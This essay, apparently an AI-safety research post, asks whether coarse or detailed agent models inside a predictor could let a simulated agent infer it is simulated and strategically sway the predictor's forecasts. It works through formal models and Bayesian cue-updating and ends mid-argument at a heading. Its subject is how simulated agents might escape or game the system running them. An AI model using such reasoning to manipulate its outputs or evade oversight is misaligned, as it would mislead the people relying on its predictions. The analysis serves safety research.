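# Does the level of detail in a model of an agent determine whether that agent can model its own situation?

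## Two ways to model an agent, and the claim about them

A predictor models some part of the world and answers questions about it. A weather model is a predictor, and so is a language model that estimates how a document continues. AI safety researchers mostly have in mind a very capable AI system that answers questions about almost anything and does nothing else. They hope it would be safer than an AI agent, which chooses actions to bring about particular outcomes. But people, companies and other AI systems are agents too, and they shape much of what a predictor would have to forecast, so it has to represent them. Researchers disagree about whether the way it represents them can itself be dangerous.

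A predictor can model a person coarsely, as someone who wants certain things and tends to pursue them, or it can reproduce the person's reasoning step by step. Much of the disagreement is about how detailed a model must be before it could notice that it is running inside a predictor and try to exploit that. On one view, only the step-by-step model could do this. On the other, the problem arises with less detail, as soon as the predictor works out what anything with a goal would do.

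A *world model* is a representation of how states of the world follow from earlier states and actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor with an explicit world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data. A separate "inference machine" takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer. An *agent model* is the part of the world model that predicts what some agent will do. The *modelled agent* is the predictor's representation of that agent, and it is easy to confuse with the real one. The predictor may represent an engineer with only three numbers, leaving out the real engineer's childhood and mortgage.

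### Why a predictor ends up with agent models

Suppose the managers of a software company ask a predictor whether a certain engineer will approve Friday's release. She has the final say. The managers read the forecast and plan around it, so the forecast can affect events.

The predictor could answer from surface statistics, such as the share of past Fridays on which a release went out. That works until something changes, such as a new deadline, a bad outage the week before, or a different engineer. Through such changes, the engineer still wants working software and no blame for an outage. A predictor that captures this can account for a thousand old emails and approvals with a few facts about what people wanted. One participant in a 2025 online discussion of world models made the general point that agents strongly predict and compress the world they live in.

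Training on text strengthens the pressure to model agents. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, points out that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate. A predictor trained on their writing therefore learns the patterns by which they pursue their goals along with the facts they report. Data that contains no agents might be enough for a designer who wants only a simulator of physics or cell biology, but it won't be enough for one who wants answers about engineers and release dates.

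### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour an observer can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and similar states to them. Dennett distinguished three approaches, or *stances*. *The Intentional Stance*, a set of teaching notes on his idea, illustrates the differences with a chess-playing computer.

From the physical stance, an observer predicts the machine's next state from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the electronics and assumes the program does what its programmers built it to do. Dennett writes that such predictions often come "without making any examination of the innards" (quoted in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*). From the intentional stance, the observer ignores the program as well, assumes the machine wants to win and understands the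 position, and expects it to make a good move.

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a long summary of Dennett's later work, lays out the recipe for that last stance. Treat the thing as a rational agent. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and which desires it ought to have. Then predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The recipe is cheap, and it fails when the assumption behind it fails, just as knowing a computer's design is no help in predicting what it will do under liquid helium.

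Dennett also imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human society particle by particle, without ever ascribing a belief to anyone. He thought they would miss something real, the pattern in human behaviour that we describe when we talk about beliefs and desires. He considered the evidence for this pattern overwhelming, but left it as an open empirical question whether a matching pattern exists inside the brain and produces the behaviour. A coarse model of an agent relies only on the pattern in behaviour, while a detailed one must also be correct about what happens inside the agent.

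### The goal description

The coarse model has a standard mathematical form. A *goal description* consists of a set of options, a utility for each option (a number for how much the agent wants what the option leads to) and a degree of rationality, written β. The probability of an action a is proportional to exp(β × the utility of a). Dividing by the sum over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one:

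$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

Economists call this the logit choice rule, and AI researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality. When β is zero, every option is equally likely, whatever the agent wants. When β is large, the agent picks its best option almost every time.

Suppose the engineer's utility is 1.0 for approving and 0.4 for delaying, and β is 2. Then exp(2 × 1.0) is about 7.39 and exp(2 × 0.4) is about 2.23, so the forecast probability of approval is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.23), or about 77%. With the same utilities and β at 10, it would be 99.8%.

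With two options, the result depends only on β multiplied by the gap between the utilities, here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A β of 1 and a gap of 1.2 would fit the engineer equally well. So we can't use her approvals in one kind of situation to separate how strongly she prefers approving from how reliably she acts on her preferences. The numbers summarise what she does rather than measure something in her head.

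Another problem with the simple formula is that it attaches utilities directly to options, as though the agent knew where each option leads. Dennett's recipe has a similar problem. Its main rule of thumb is to credit an agent with the relevant truths that its experience has made available, but jbkjr notes that this rule fails to capture false beliefs.

A separate belief variable fixes this. Let b(s) be the probability that the agent assigns to each possible state s of the world. An action's expected utility, the sum over states of b(s) × U(a, s), then replaces its plain utility. Suppose approving has a utility of 1.0 if the release is sound and −1.0 if it has a serious defect, while delaying has a utility of 0.4 either way. An engineer who is certain that the release is sound approves with probability 77%, as before. For an engineer who sees a 30% chance of a defect, approving has an expected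 utility of 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.4, the same as delaying, so the predicted probability that she approves drops to 50%.

The forecast drops even if the release is flawless and the predictor has test results that prove it, because the forecast depends on what she believes. The predictor now contains two accounts of the release, its own and the one it attributes to her. The attributed account is a single number about one fact, but the mathematics allows a modeller to add more.

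### Imitation and emulation

The usual way to build a general predictor is learned imitation, in which a neural network is trained on records of what people did or wrote and learns to map circumstances to likely actions. Hardly anyone builds one by writing down utilities. Raymond D, in an online comment on inferring behaviour from goals, offers decision transformers as a toy model. These networks are trained on recorded play, of Atari games for instance, and each record includes the score that the player went on to get. When given a high target score, the network outputs the moves that usually precede high scores. It plays like an agent, although its designers trained it only to predict. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues observe that if a user puts a goal in a language model's prompt, the output approximates what a person with that goal would have written.

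Such a network could compute its answer in different ways. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess network that proposes a move instantly, leaving any planning implicit, with a chess program that searches explicitly through a tree of continuations. Similarly, a network that imitates the engineer might store something like a table of her habits or something close to the goal description above, or it might partly rerun her thinking. These possibilities differ in *grain*, which is how finely an agent model reproduces the agent's internal processing. Learned imitation has no fixed grain, and someone who trains a network to imitate people can't choose its grain directly.

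*Cognitive emulation*, at the fine end, is an agent model that reproduces the steps of the agent's reasoning. A cognitive emulation of the engineer would start with her opening the test report on Thursday afternoon, rather than with the numbers 1.0 and 0.4. The modelled engineer reads that two tests failed and recognises one of them as a test that fails at random. She remembers the outage in March and who had to explain it, checks whether the other failure touches the payment code, considers asking a colleague, notices the time, and decides. Each of these states is a computation that feeds the next. If the predictor runs the process a hundred times with small variations and 77 runs end in approval, it reports a 77% chance of approval.

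The goal description gave the same forecast, so the managers couldn't tell from the number which kind of model produced it. But the emulation, unlike the goal description, had to include whatever the engineer would draw on while deciding. If she knows that her managers consult a forecasting system about her, that knowledge may come up in the emulation too.

Accurate prediction can require more detail than a goal description provides. In the comments on jbkjr's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the success of the intentional stance in familiar circumstances gives no reason to trust it in unfamiliar ones. jbkjr largely agreed, and replied that a model that must work in new situations should mirror the processes that cause the behaviour as closely as possible. They were discussing AI systems, but the point applies equally to the engineer. A goal description fitted to two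 years of routine releases may be useless on the day she discovers a security hole, and a model of how she reasons has a better chance. Questions about new situations are also the ones for which people most want a powerful predictor.

### The claim, in three steps

The view that coarse agent models are safer appeared in an exchange in September 2025. In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025), who works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, proposed building a powerful, readable world model with no agent on top of it. Ruthenis counted such a model as safe only if, among other things, it "doesn't spawn superintelligent simulacra", meaning dangerous agents simulated inside it. A commenter replied that an accurate world model has to include agents, and that some of them should think of acting as though someone were simulating them. Ruthenis agreed that escapes by simulated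 agents are a main failure to guard against, and answered in part that the planned model would use abstractions as its basic units. In a large class of situations, it would therefore only approximate the agents that might try to escape, without simulating their workings.

Soto raised the same worry about language models in a forum comment, arguing that an agent simulated by such a model could treat the whole model as its environment and try to game it.

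For the worry to come true, three things have to happen, and the exchange runs them together:

1. Representing the surroundings. The agent model has to contain something that stands for the world around the agent. For the engineer this means the release, the office, the managers and the forecasting system they consult.
2. Inferring simulated status. From what it represents, the modelled agent has to conclude that it exists only as a computation inside a predictor. A modelled engineer who knows that forecasting systems exist hasn't yet concluded that she is inside one.
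3. Influencing the output. The modelled agent's action has to change the predictor's answer, and the agent model has to select the action because of that change.

The last clause matters because whatever the modelled engineer does affects the forecast, which is a report of what she does. *Strategic influence* is narrower. It would occur if the modelled engineer approved a release she would otherwise have delayed, because she wants the managers to announce a launch date and a high forecast leads them to do so.

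The claim about detail is that only a cognitive emulation can complete all three steps, and that a goal description fails at representing the surroundings. The claim is intuitive because standard models of rational choice, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them, treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment, with no need to reason about itself. The formula above is such a model. It contains only two utilities and a β, so it has no term for an office, let alone a predictor.

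The claim states only a necessary condition, so it is consistent with most emulations, perhaps nearly all, never suspecting anything. To refute it, a critic would have to find a coarse agent model that represents its surroundings, or a route to strategic influence that skips one of the earlier steps. Even if the claim is true, it shows only that coarse models are free of one particular danger.

### The rival claim

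The commenter who challenged Ruthenis had already written an essay, *Weeping Agents*, which identifies a different source of danger. The title refers to the Weeping Angels, monsters from the television series *Doctor Who*. Anything that holds the image of a Weeping Angel becomes one. According to the essay, anything that holds the image of an agent likewise acquires agency, "not through the will of the agent" but "by logical necessity". The essay's reasoning is that agents choose their actions by looking ahead to possible futures, so a true description of what they do already contains the results of that choosing, even if nobody inside the model notices anything.

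*Ascribed optimization* is a more neutral name for what the essay describes. It is the search for goal-achieving actions that a predictor performs, or finds a substitute for, when it treats something as pursuing a goal. The engineer's goal description contains a tiny amount of it, the comparison of 1.0 with 0.4. If the managers instead ask what a brilliant engineer would do to get the release out by Friday, whatever it takes, the predictor is no longer choosing between two listed options. To answer well, it has to find effective ways of getting the release out.

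This kind of ascription also applies to things other than people. On Dennett's account, as the philosopher Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if assuming that it behaves rationally helps predict what it does. A predictor could ascribe goals to a market, a virus or an imaginary engineer.

It could be true both that only emulations can work out that they are simulated and that goal descriptions bring dangers of their own. But the two claims have different implications for designers. Coarse agent models are a safety measure if the first claim describes the only danger, but if *Weeping Agents* is right, making the agent model coarser does not solve the essential problem.

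Designers already face this choice. Fornasiere and colleagues work at LawZero, a research organisation that is building Scientist AI, the predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues. They want it to have no goals of its own but to cover everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". Bengio and colleagues say that the scientific modelling of agents "does not require the modeler themselves to be an agent", which comes close to denying the claim in *Weeping Agents*. One of the main uses they propose for the system is as a guardrail that estimates whether an action proposed by another, untrusted AI agent is likely to cause harm. To do this, the predictor may well need a good model of an AI agent that is highly capable, possibly deceptive, and well informed about how guardrails work.

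## What an agent model must contain to represent its surroundings

The engineer's goal description has no term for her surroundings, but the managers used it to answer only one question. Suppose they also want to know how she would get a release out through another team, or what she would do if she had to repair the payment code by Thursday and then win over a sceptical colleague. To predict her behaviour correctly in hundreds of such cases, an agent model has to reflect, in some form, the causes and effects in her workplace.

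### Competence at many goals determines a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent must learn how its world works to become good at a wide range of goals.

In this setup, the environment is a finite set of states. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability P that depends only on s and a. A world model here means an approximation of these transition probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, the probabilities never change, there are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

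A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals combine into chains ("repair the code, then get the tests to pass, then obtain the sign-off") and into alternatives ("do all that, or hand the release to another team"). The *goal depth* n is the number of simple goals in the longest chain, three in this example.

An agent, for the purposes of the theorem, is a rule (a *policy*) that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its *failure rate* δ compares it with the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time, and a guarantee of this kind has to hold for every goal up to depth n. From such a policy alone, Richens and colleagues can compute an estimate P̂ of any transition probability, with an error of at most

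$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound at depth 2 is about 0.75, which is useless because any number between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value. At depth 101 the bound is about 0.07, so the estimate lies between 0.43 and 0.57. Greater depth can also make up for lower competence. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, gives the same bound of 0.07 if its guarantee extends to depth 901.

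The extraction method is to offer the agent bets and watch which ones it takes. One of the engineer's tests fails at random, and P is the chance that a rerun passes. The agent meets its goal if it presses a green button and the test then passes at most k times in ten reruns, or if it presses a red button and the test then passes more than k times. The agent can't influence whether the test passes, so the button it presses first shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely.

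As k increases one step at a time, a perfect agent facing P = 0.5 presses red up to k = 4, where more than four passes has a 62% chance, and green from k = 5 on, where at most five passes has a 62% chance. The switch at 5 out of 10 gives the estimate 0.5. If P were 0.7, the switch would come at 7. An imperfect agent with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from 4 to 6, which is why the error grows with the failure rate. More reruns make the estimate more accurate, but they also make the goal deeper (ten reruns already make a chain of depth 21). Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields the whole world model without examining the agent's internals.

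The result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step, which Richens and colleagues call *myopic*. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent reveals nothing about any transition probability. Such an agent needs only a list of which action is best for each target. In an environment where all actions had the same effects, every such list would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so nobody can infer the probabilities from the list. The engineer's goal description is myopic in this sense because it compares two options only once.

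The theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random, but a goal description with a finite β always includes some randomness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, provided that δ is below one half. The threshold is needed because an agent that chose between the two buttons by flipping a coin would get at least half the best possible success rate on every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below the threshold, the agent's choices still determine a world model, but less precisely. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller class of goals is enough to determine a world model.

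Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. These agents already planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a world model from behaviour. It is not evidence that agents built without a world model acquire one, and only the proof supports that claim.

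### Why grain drops out

The proof uses only the policy's actions, so two agent models that return the same actions for the same goals determine the same world model, even if one is a short planning program and the other simulates the engineer's every thought. How much of the world they determine depends on the range and depth of the goals that the agent model has to get right. A coarse model that correctly predicts how she would carry out hundred-step projects determines a good deal about her office. An emulation of the half minute she spends reading the test report may determine almost nothing if it is used only to predict whether she frowns.

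A defender of the claim about detail can object that "determines" is a weak word. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a world model exists in the policy, and they make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, but choosing actions from it would not involve using a representation of the office.

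I think this objection is correct, but the claim still fails once its first step is revised to meet it. The revised step is that the agent model must represent its surroundings *in a form its own computation can use*. A table doesn't do that, but nobody can store a table for every project an engineer might take on. The obvious compact substitute is a planner that searches an explicit world model for actions that lead to the goal. Such a planner constantly uses its representation of the office, yet it is a coarse model of the engineer because it reproduces none of the steps in her thinking.

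The world that an agent model determines can differ from the real one. If the engineer wrongly believes that the test server is an exact copy of the live one, an accurate model of her has to reproduce the actions that follow from that error. Richens and colleagues show that their proof also covers this case if they assume that the agent does well according to its own world model instead of the true one. The same procedure then recovers the agent's world model, including its mistakes.

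### The environment need not include the predictor

The recovered model describes the environment in which the agent acts. For the engineer, this means builds, tests, sign-offs and colleagues. The theorem gives no reason to expect the model to include the forecasting system unless achieving some goal depends on that system. Suppose the managers announce a launch date whenever the forecast of approval is high, and the agent model has to predict correctly how the engineer would try to get a date announced. Her policy then has to reflect how her record of approvals affects the forecast and how the forecast affects the announcement. An agent model that never has to handle such a goal can leave out both effects, however detailed it is otherwise.

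An agent's model can also omit rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1%, at δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such transitions. If the forecasting system affects the engineer's work on one Friday in a hundred, an agent model could omit that effect and remain very accurate.

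An agent model that includes the forecasting system still represents it as a machine down the corridor, and no state of the office shows that the modelled engineer is inside such a machine. The original theorem covers only environments that the agent fully observes, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Cifuentes extends the result to partly observed environments. But an agent must track a hidden fact to be competent only if that fact affects which actions work. If approving a release has the same effects on the simulated office as on the real one, the engineer can be perfectly competent in both without any belief about which she is in.

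### Models of agents that model other agents

Unlike a build server, the forecasting system contains a model of the engineer. To represent the system properly, an agent model must therefore represent the system's model of the agent, here the engineer. Researchers in multi-agent planning formalize this with the *interactive POMDP*.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that can't see the state of its world and has to act on probabilities. The standard example is a game with two doors. The player gains 10 points for opening the door that hides a prize and loses 100 for opening the one that hides a tiger. The player can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After each growl, the player updates its probability that the tiger is on the left, and it opens a door once it is sure enough.

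In a two-player version, the second player may open doors too, after which the tiger's location is random again. An ordinary POMDP can represent the second player only as noise, for example as a 10% chance per turn that each door opens. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, point out that this makes earlier growls less informative and prevents the first player from learning anything about the second. In their framework, the first player has beliefs about both the tiger and the second player.

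These beliefs are about two kinds of model. A *subintentional* model predicts the other agent's actions without attributing reasons to it. It might give every action the same probability, give each action a fixed frequency, or represent the agent as a *finite state controller*, a machine that moves between internal states according to fixed rules. An *intentional* model represents the other agent as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cite Dennett for this idea. An intentional model is close to a goal description with a belief variable.

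The other agent's beliefs may concern the first agent, whose beliefs concern the other agent, and so on. To stop the regress, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the models up in levels. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. An agent at level 1 also has beliefs about which level-0 model fits the other agent. At level 2 it has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on upwards. In the notation of *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), the states about which agent i has beliefs at level l are

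$$IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1}$$

where S is the set of physical states and M is the set of models of the other agent j, one level down. The level is the *nesting depth* of the agent model.

For the modelled engineer, the levels work out as follows:

| Nesting depth | What the modelled engineer has beliefs about | How the forecasting system figures in them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The release, the tests, the launch date | Only as noise, such as a 30% chance that a date gets announced |
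| 1 | The same, and level-0 models of the forecasting system | As something that produces forecasts, but has no model of her |
| 2 | The same, and level-1 models of the forecasting system | As something that has a model of her and forecasts from it |

A modelled agent needs at least level 1 to represent the predictor as a predictor, and at least level 2 to represent it as containing a model of the agent. The engineer would need the latter to wonder whether she is that model. However, the framework doesn't limit what counts as a physical state, so a modeller could add "this is a simulation" to the list by hand. An engineer at level 0 could then assign a probability to being simulated, though she would have no idea what was simulating her or why.

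### Nesting depth and grain can vary separately

Little of this requires a detailed model. Suppose again that the managers announce a launch date if the forecast is above 70%, and that the announcement raises the value of approving from 1.0 to 1.2 for the engineer, because a delay would now embarrass her. Delaying is still worth 0.4, and β is still 2.

The forecasting system's model of the engineer is at level 0 and ignores announcements, so it uses 1.0 and 0.4 and gives 77%, as before. The forecasting system, at level 1, therefore predicts 77%. The modelled engineer at level 2 anticipates this forecast, expects the managers to announce a date, and values approving at 1.2. Her probability of approving rises to exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + 1), or about 83%. This agent model contains the predictor and the predictor's model of her, and it is small enough to write on an index card. It has no memories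 of the outage in March and no train of thought. The modelled engineer reacts to the forecast she expects but doesn't try to change it.

A model can be detailed without containing any nested models. A finite state controller can have a million internal states and follow a real process through all of them, yet still be a subintentional model, with no beliefs about anybody. Similarly, a cognitive emulation of an engineer at a company without a forecasting system would include her doubts about the payment code and the look on her colleague's face, but nothing that predicts her.

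Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define the nesting of an agent's beliefs separately from the details of its implementation. An agent's *type* consists of its beliefs, including any nesting, and its preferences and abilities, whatever machinery implements them. Processor speed and memory belong to a separate "complete type", which would make predictions more accurate but also more complicated. They left the complete type for later work.

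Nesting models of agents inside one another takes more computation, but how much more depends on how the modeller simplifies. In the interactive POMDP framework, if an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of M to the power l ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) uses a coarser scheme, the nested MDP, in which every agent sees the full state of the world. Its running time grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning. Here, less detail makes deep nesting practical, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the claim about detail.

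No finite level of nesting is quite enough. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that an agent with a fixed nesting depth can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Full optimality would require each agent to model the other's model of itself without end, which leads to an impossibility similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A predictor therefore has to stop at some level, and the agent it models will have a slightly simplified picture of the predictor.

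The best defence of the claim about detail is that finer-grained models tend to contain more nesting in practice, though they need not. An emulation includes whatever the real person knows about forecasting systems, while a goal description includes each item only if there is a reason for it. But accuracy can be that reason. In the example above, a forecast of 77% is wrong by six percentage points and a model with two more layers corrects it, so training that rewards accuracy favours the extra layers. The same would be true wherever people react to predictions about themselves, and a widely used predictor would make forecasts about many such people.

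The framework's nested models leave out the direct effect a modelled agent can have on the system modelling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent's action directly changes another agent's models, which they say rules out "mind control". This assumption holds for the real engineer, who can affect the forecasting system only through emails and approvals that it later reads, but not for the modelled engineer, whose decision goes straight into the forecast. In a level-2 model built to their definitions, the modelled engineer would believe she is in the real engineer's position.

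### Self-reference is cheap, but knowledge of one's circumstances is not

An agent model can contain a description of itself without being large or detailed. This follows from the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The theorem states that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, there is a program that behaves exactly as the procedure does when given the program's own text as that input.

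Programmers know the trick from *quines*, programs that print their own code. An English version is: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following this instruction reproduces the whole line. The same words appear first as an instruction and then as the text it acts on, so the quoted copy doesn't need to contain a smaller copy of the whole line. A similar device could give even the three-number model of the engineer access to its own complete description.

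A program's code is the same wherever it runs. If one copy runs on a laptop and another inside a predictor, neither can tell from its code which copy it is. The code also doesn't contain the date, the purpose of the run or the identity of whoever will read the output. An agent model has to get such facts from its inputs or its training, and a simulated agent can get less of this information than the real one.

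*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an expert stock trader who has a private source of information. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. A network trained to predict these trades from records that omit the private source correctly learns that they end in profit. When someone uses the network to generate trades, it buys or sells at random and still predicts a profit, because it treats its own trade as evidence of private information that no one had. Earlier work named this failure *auto-suggestive delusion*.

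Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on games in which experts who know the code open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game. The other five vary and don't appear in the data, so the network can't learn them. The researchers then trained the network further on its own attempts, marking those that left the lock shut as failures. This mainly improved its predictions of its own success. The gap between those predictions and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure, while its accuracy at the game rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

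A simulated agent can also be wrong about what it will do next. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence* and demonstrate it with a three-round game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. The best play is three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose a network learns the game from players who choose at random, so all eight sequences are equally common. The four that begin with a heart yield two wins on average, and the four that begin with a diamond yield one, so two thirds of winning games begin with a heart. If someone asks the network to play like a winner, it therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it opened with a diamond, it would play two more diamonds and win, because winners who open with a diamond always continue that way. The network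 chooses its first card as though a random player were going to choose the other two.

The network in this example predicts its training data perfectly. A larger network or more games of the same kind would not change the error, because it comes from the difference between the players in the data and the player the network is now simulating. Fitting the data more closely therefore doesn't guarantee that a simulated agent has a correct model of its own later behaviour, which is surely one of the more important parts of its surroundings.

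This limitation applies to learned imitation but would not apply to a faithful emulation of a particular person. The engineer has expectations about what she will do next week, and an emulation of her would include them, right or wrong. Douglas and colleagues suggest that designers might exploit the limitation in imitating networks by choosing training data that leaves powerful simulated agents mistaken about which parts of the world they can affect.

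Such a safeguard would be fragile, because further training on the network's own output removes the error. In the card game, each round of retraining on the network's own wins doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, so the probability rises from one third to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games like this the process converges on optimal play. They also tested it on noughts and crosses, with a network trained on all 255,168 possible games and told to win against a random opponent. Its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. Their direct measure of incoherence fell and then rose again, which is consistent with their theory because it predicts a decline only in the limit. The better scores are therefore only indirect evidence that the network's picture of its own play had improved. The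 games are tiny, and their numbers shouldn't be applied to large language models. But developers routinely train language models on their own outputs to turn them into assistants, and by this argument the same training would teach a simulated agent to expect its own future moves.

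## How a simulated reasoner could infer that it is simulated

The modelled engineer could know every fact about her company, including that a forecasting system is emulating her now, and still not know whether she is the engineer in the office or the one in the system. She would lack a *self-locating belief*, a belief about where, when or who one is. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) points out that people get such beliefs from watches and street signs, and lose them when they learn that the watch is broken.

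Philosophers describe these beliefs with *centered worlds*. A centered world is a complete description of how everything is, plus a marker for one individual at one time. The centered worlds of the engineer in the office at three o'clock and her emulation at three o'clock have the same description and differ only in the marker. The modelled engineer infers that she is simulated by shifting enough of her probability to the centered world that marks her as the one inside the forecasting system.

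### The starting probability

In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a moon base when he receives a message from people who never lie. They say they have built a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that its experiences always match his, and that they will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give equal probability to being Dr. Evil and to being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

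The general principle, called *indifference*, is that two centered worlds should get equal probability if they belong to the same world and the individuals at their centers are in states that feel exactly alike. It doesn't apply to the ordinary sceptical worry that one is a lone brain in a vat, because the lone brain would be in a different world from the one we believe we live in. Elga thinks it reasonable to give that possibility very little credence.

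Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 0.2% chance that the forecasting system is running one emulation of her that feels just like her own afternoon. Under indifference, if that emulation exists, she is as likely to be the emulation as the original, so her overall probability of being the emulation is 0.1%. If she knew that the system was running a hundred such emulations, her probability of being one of them would be 100/101, or about 99%.

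Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field about a similar predicament. A maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that their experiences come from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". He now has good reason to wonder whether he is a brain in a vat himself, even though nothing in the room is faulty.

Elga also tried to prove the principle. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al, and if it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance, which implies that being Al and being the duplicate were equally likely.

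Azhar and colleagues reply that the argument is circular. Whoever wakes knows that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads. If he was already 90% sure of being Al, heads has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and tails a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so his probability of heads should rise to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began by thinking he was equally likely to be Al or not. They still consider equal probabilities a reasonable default. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects even that, because he thinks such principles confuse uncertainty with risk. Unlike someone facing a known gamble, Al may have no basis for any exact probability.

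A predictor therefore can't derive the engineer's starting probability from logic alone. It has to learn how much weight she gives to the idea. If the real engineer is 99% sure that she is an emulation, she is wrong, but an accurate model of her will be equally sure. Both infer that they are simulated from what they know about the company, without detecting any sign of simulation.

### Updating on cues

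Detection would require evidence that favours one marker over the other. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a cue:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{simulated})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{real})}$$

Say the engineer begins with odds of 1 to 1,000 that she is simulated, then finds no build log entries from before Monday. She estimates that this would happen in half of simulated offices, because nobody bothered to invent older entries, and in 1% of real ones, because someone might have deleted them. The missing entries are therefore 50 times more likely in a simulation, so her odds become 50 to 1,000, a probability of about 5%. Then she finds that a colleague has no memory of the outage in March. If this is also 50 times more likely in a simulation, and independent of the missing entries, her odds become 2,500 to 1,000, a probability of about 71%.

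The 71% figure depends heavily on the two cues being independent. A new team that had just moved to a new server would explain both oddities. If, once she has seen the log, her colleague's ignorance is only twice as likely in a simulation as outside one, she ends at 9%. The result also depends on the starting probability. The same two independent cues would take someone who began at one in a million only to 0.25%.

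### Why a faithful emulation has nothing to detect

Now suppose the emulation receives exactly the same inputs as the real engineer and processes them exactly as she does. The log is then incomplete in the simulated office only if it is incomplete in the real one. Every cue is equally likely in both cases, so the fraction in Bayes' rule equals 1 and the odds do not change, however many cues she collects.

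The philosopher David Chalmers says in Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* that a perfect simulation is, almost by definition, indistinguishable from what it simulates, and that any evidence against being in one could itself be simulated.

A faithful emulation could not discover that it is simulated by reasoning that it is conscious. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, disputes the usual reasons for thinking that a mind could run on any material. If computers can't have experiences, the real engineer could perhaps reason that she has them and is therefore real. But a faithful emulation of her would carry out the same reasoning and arrive at the same statement, that it is real. The forecast depends only on the reasoning, whether or not experience accompanies it.

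Even the most detailed model possible of a person, given matching inputs, can discover nothing about its situation that the real person couldn't. This is awkward for the claim about detail, which suggests that a more detailed model should be better able to discover its situation. A cue can carry information only if the simulated and real cases differ in the agent, its surroundings, or how often such a situation arises.

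### Flaws in the agent and in its surroundings

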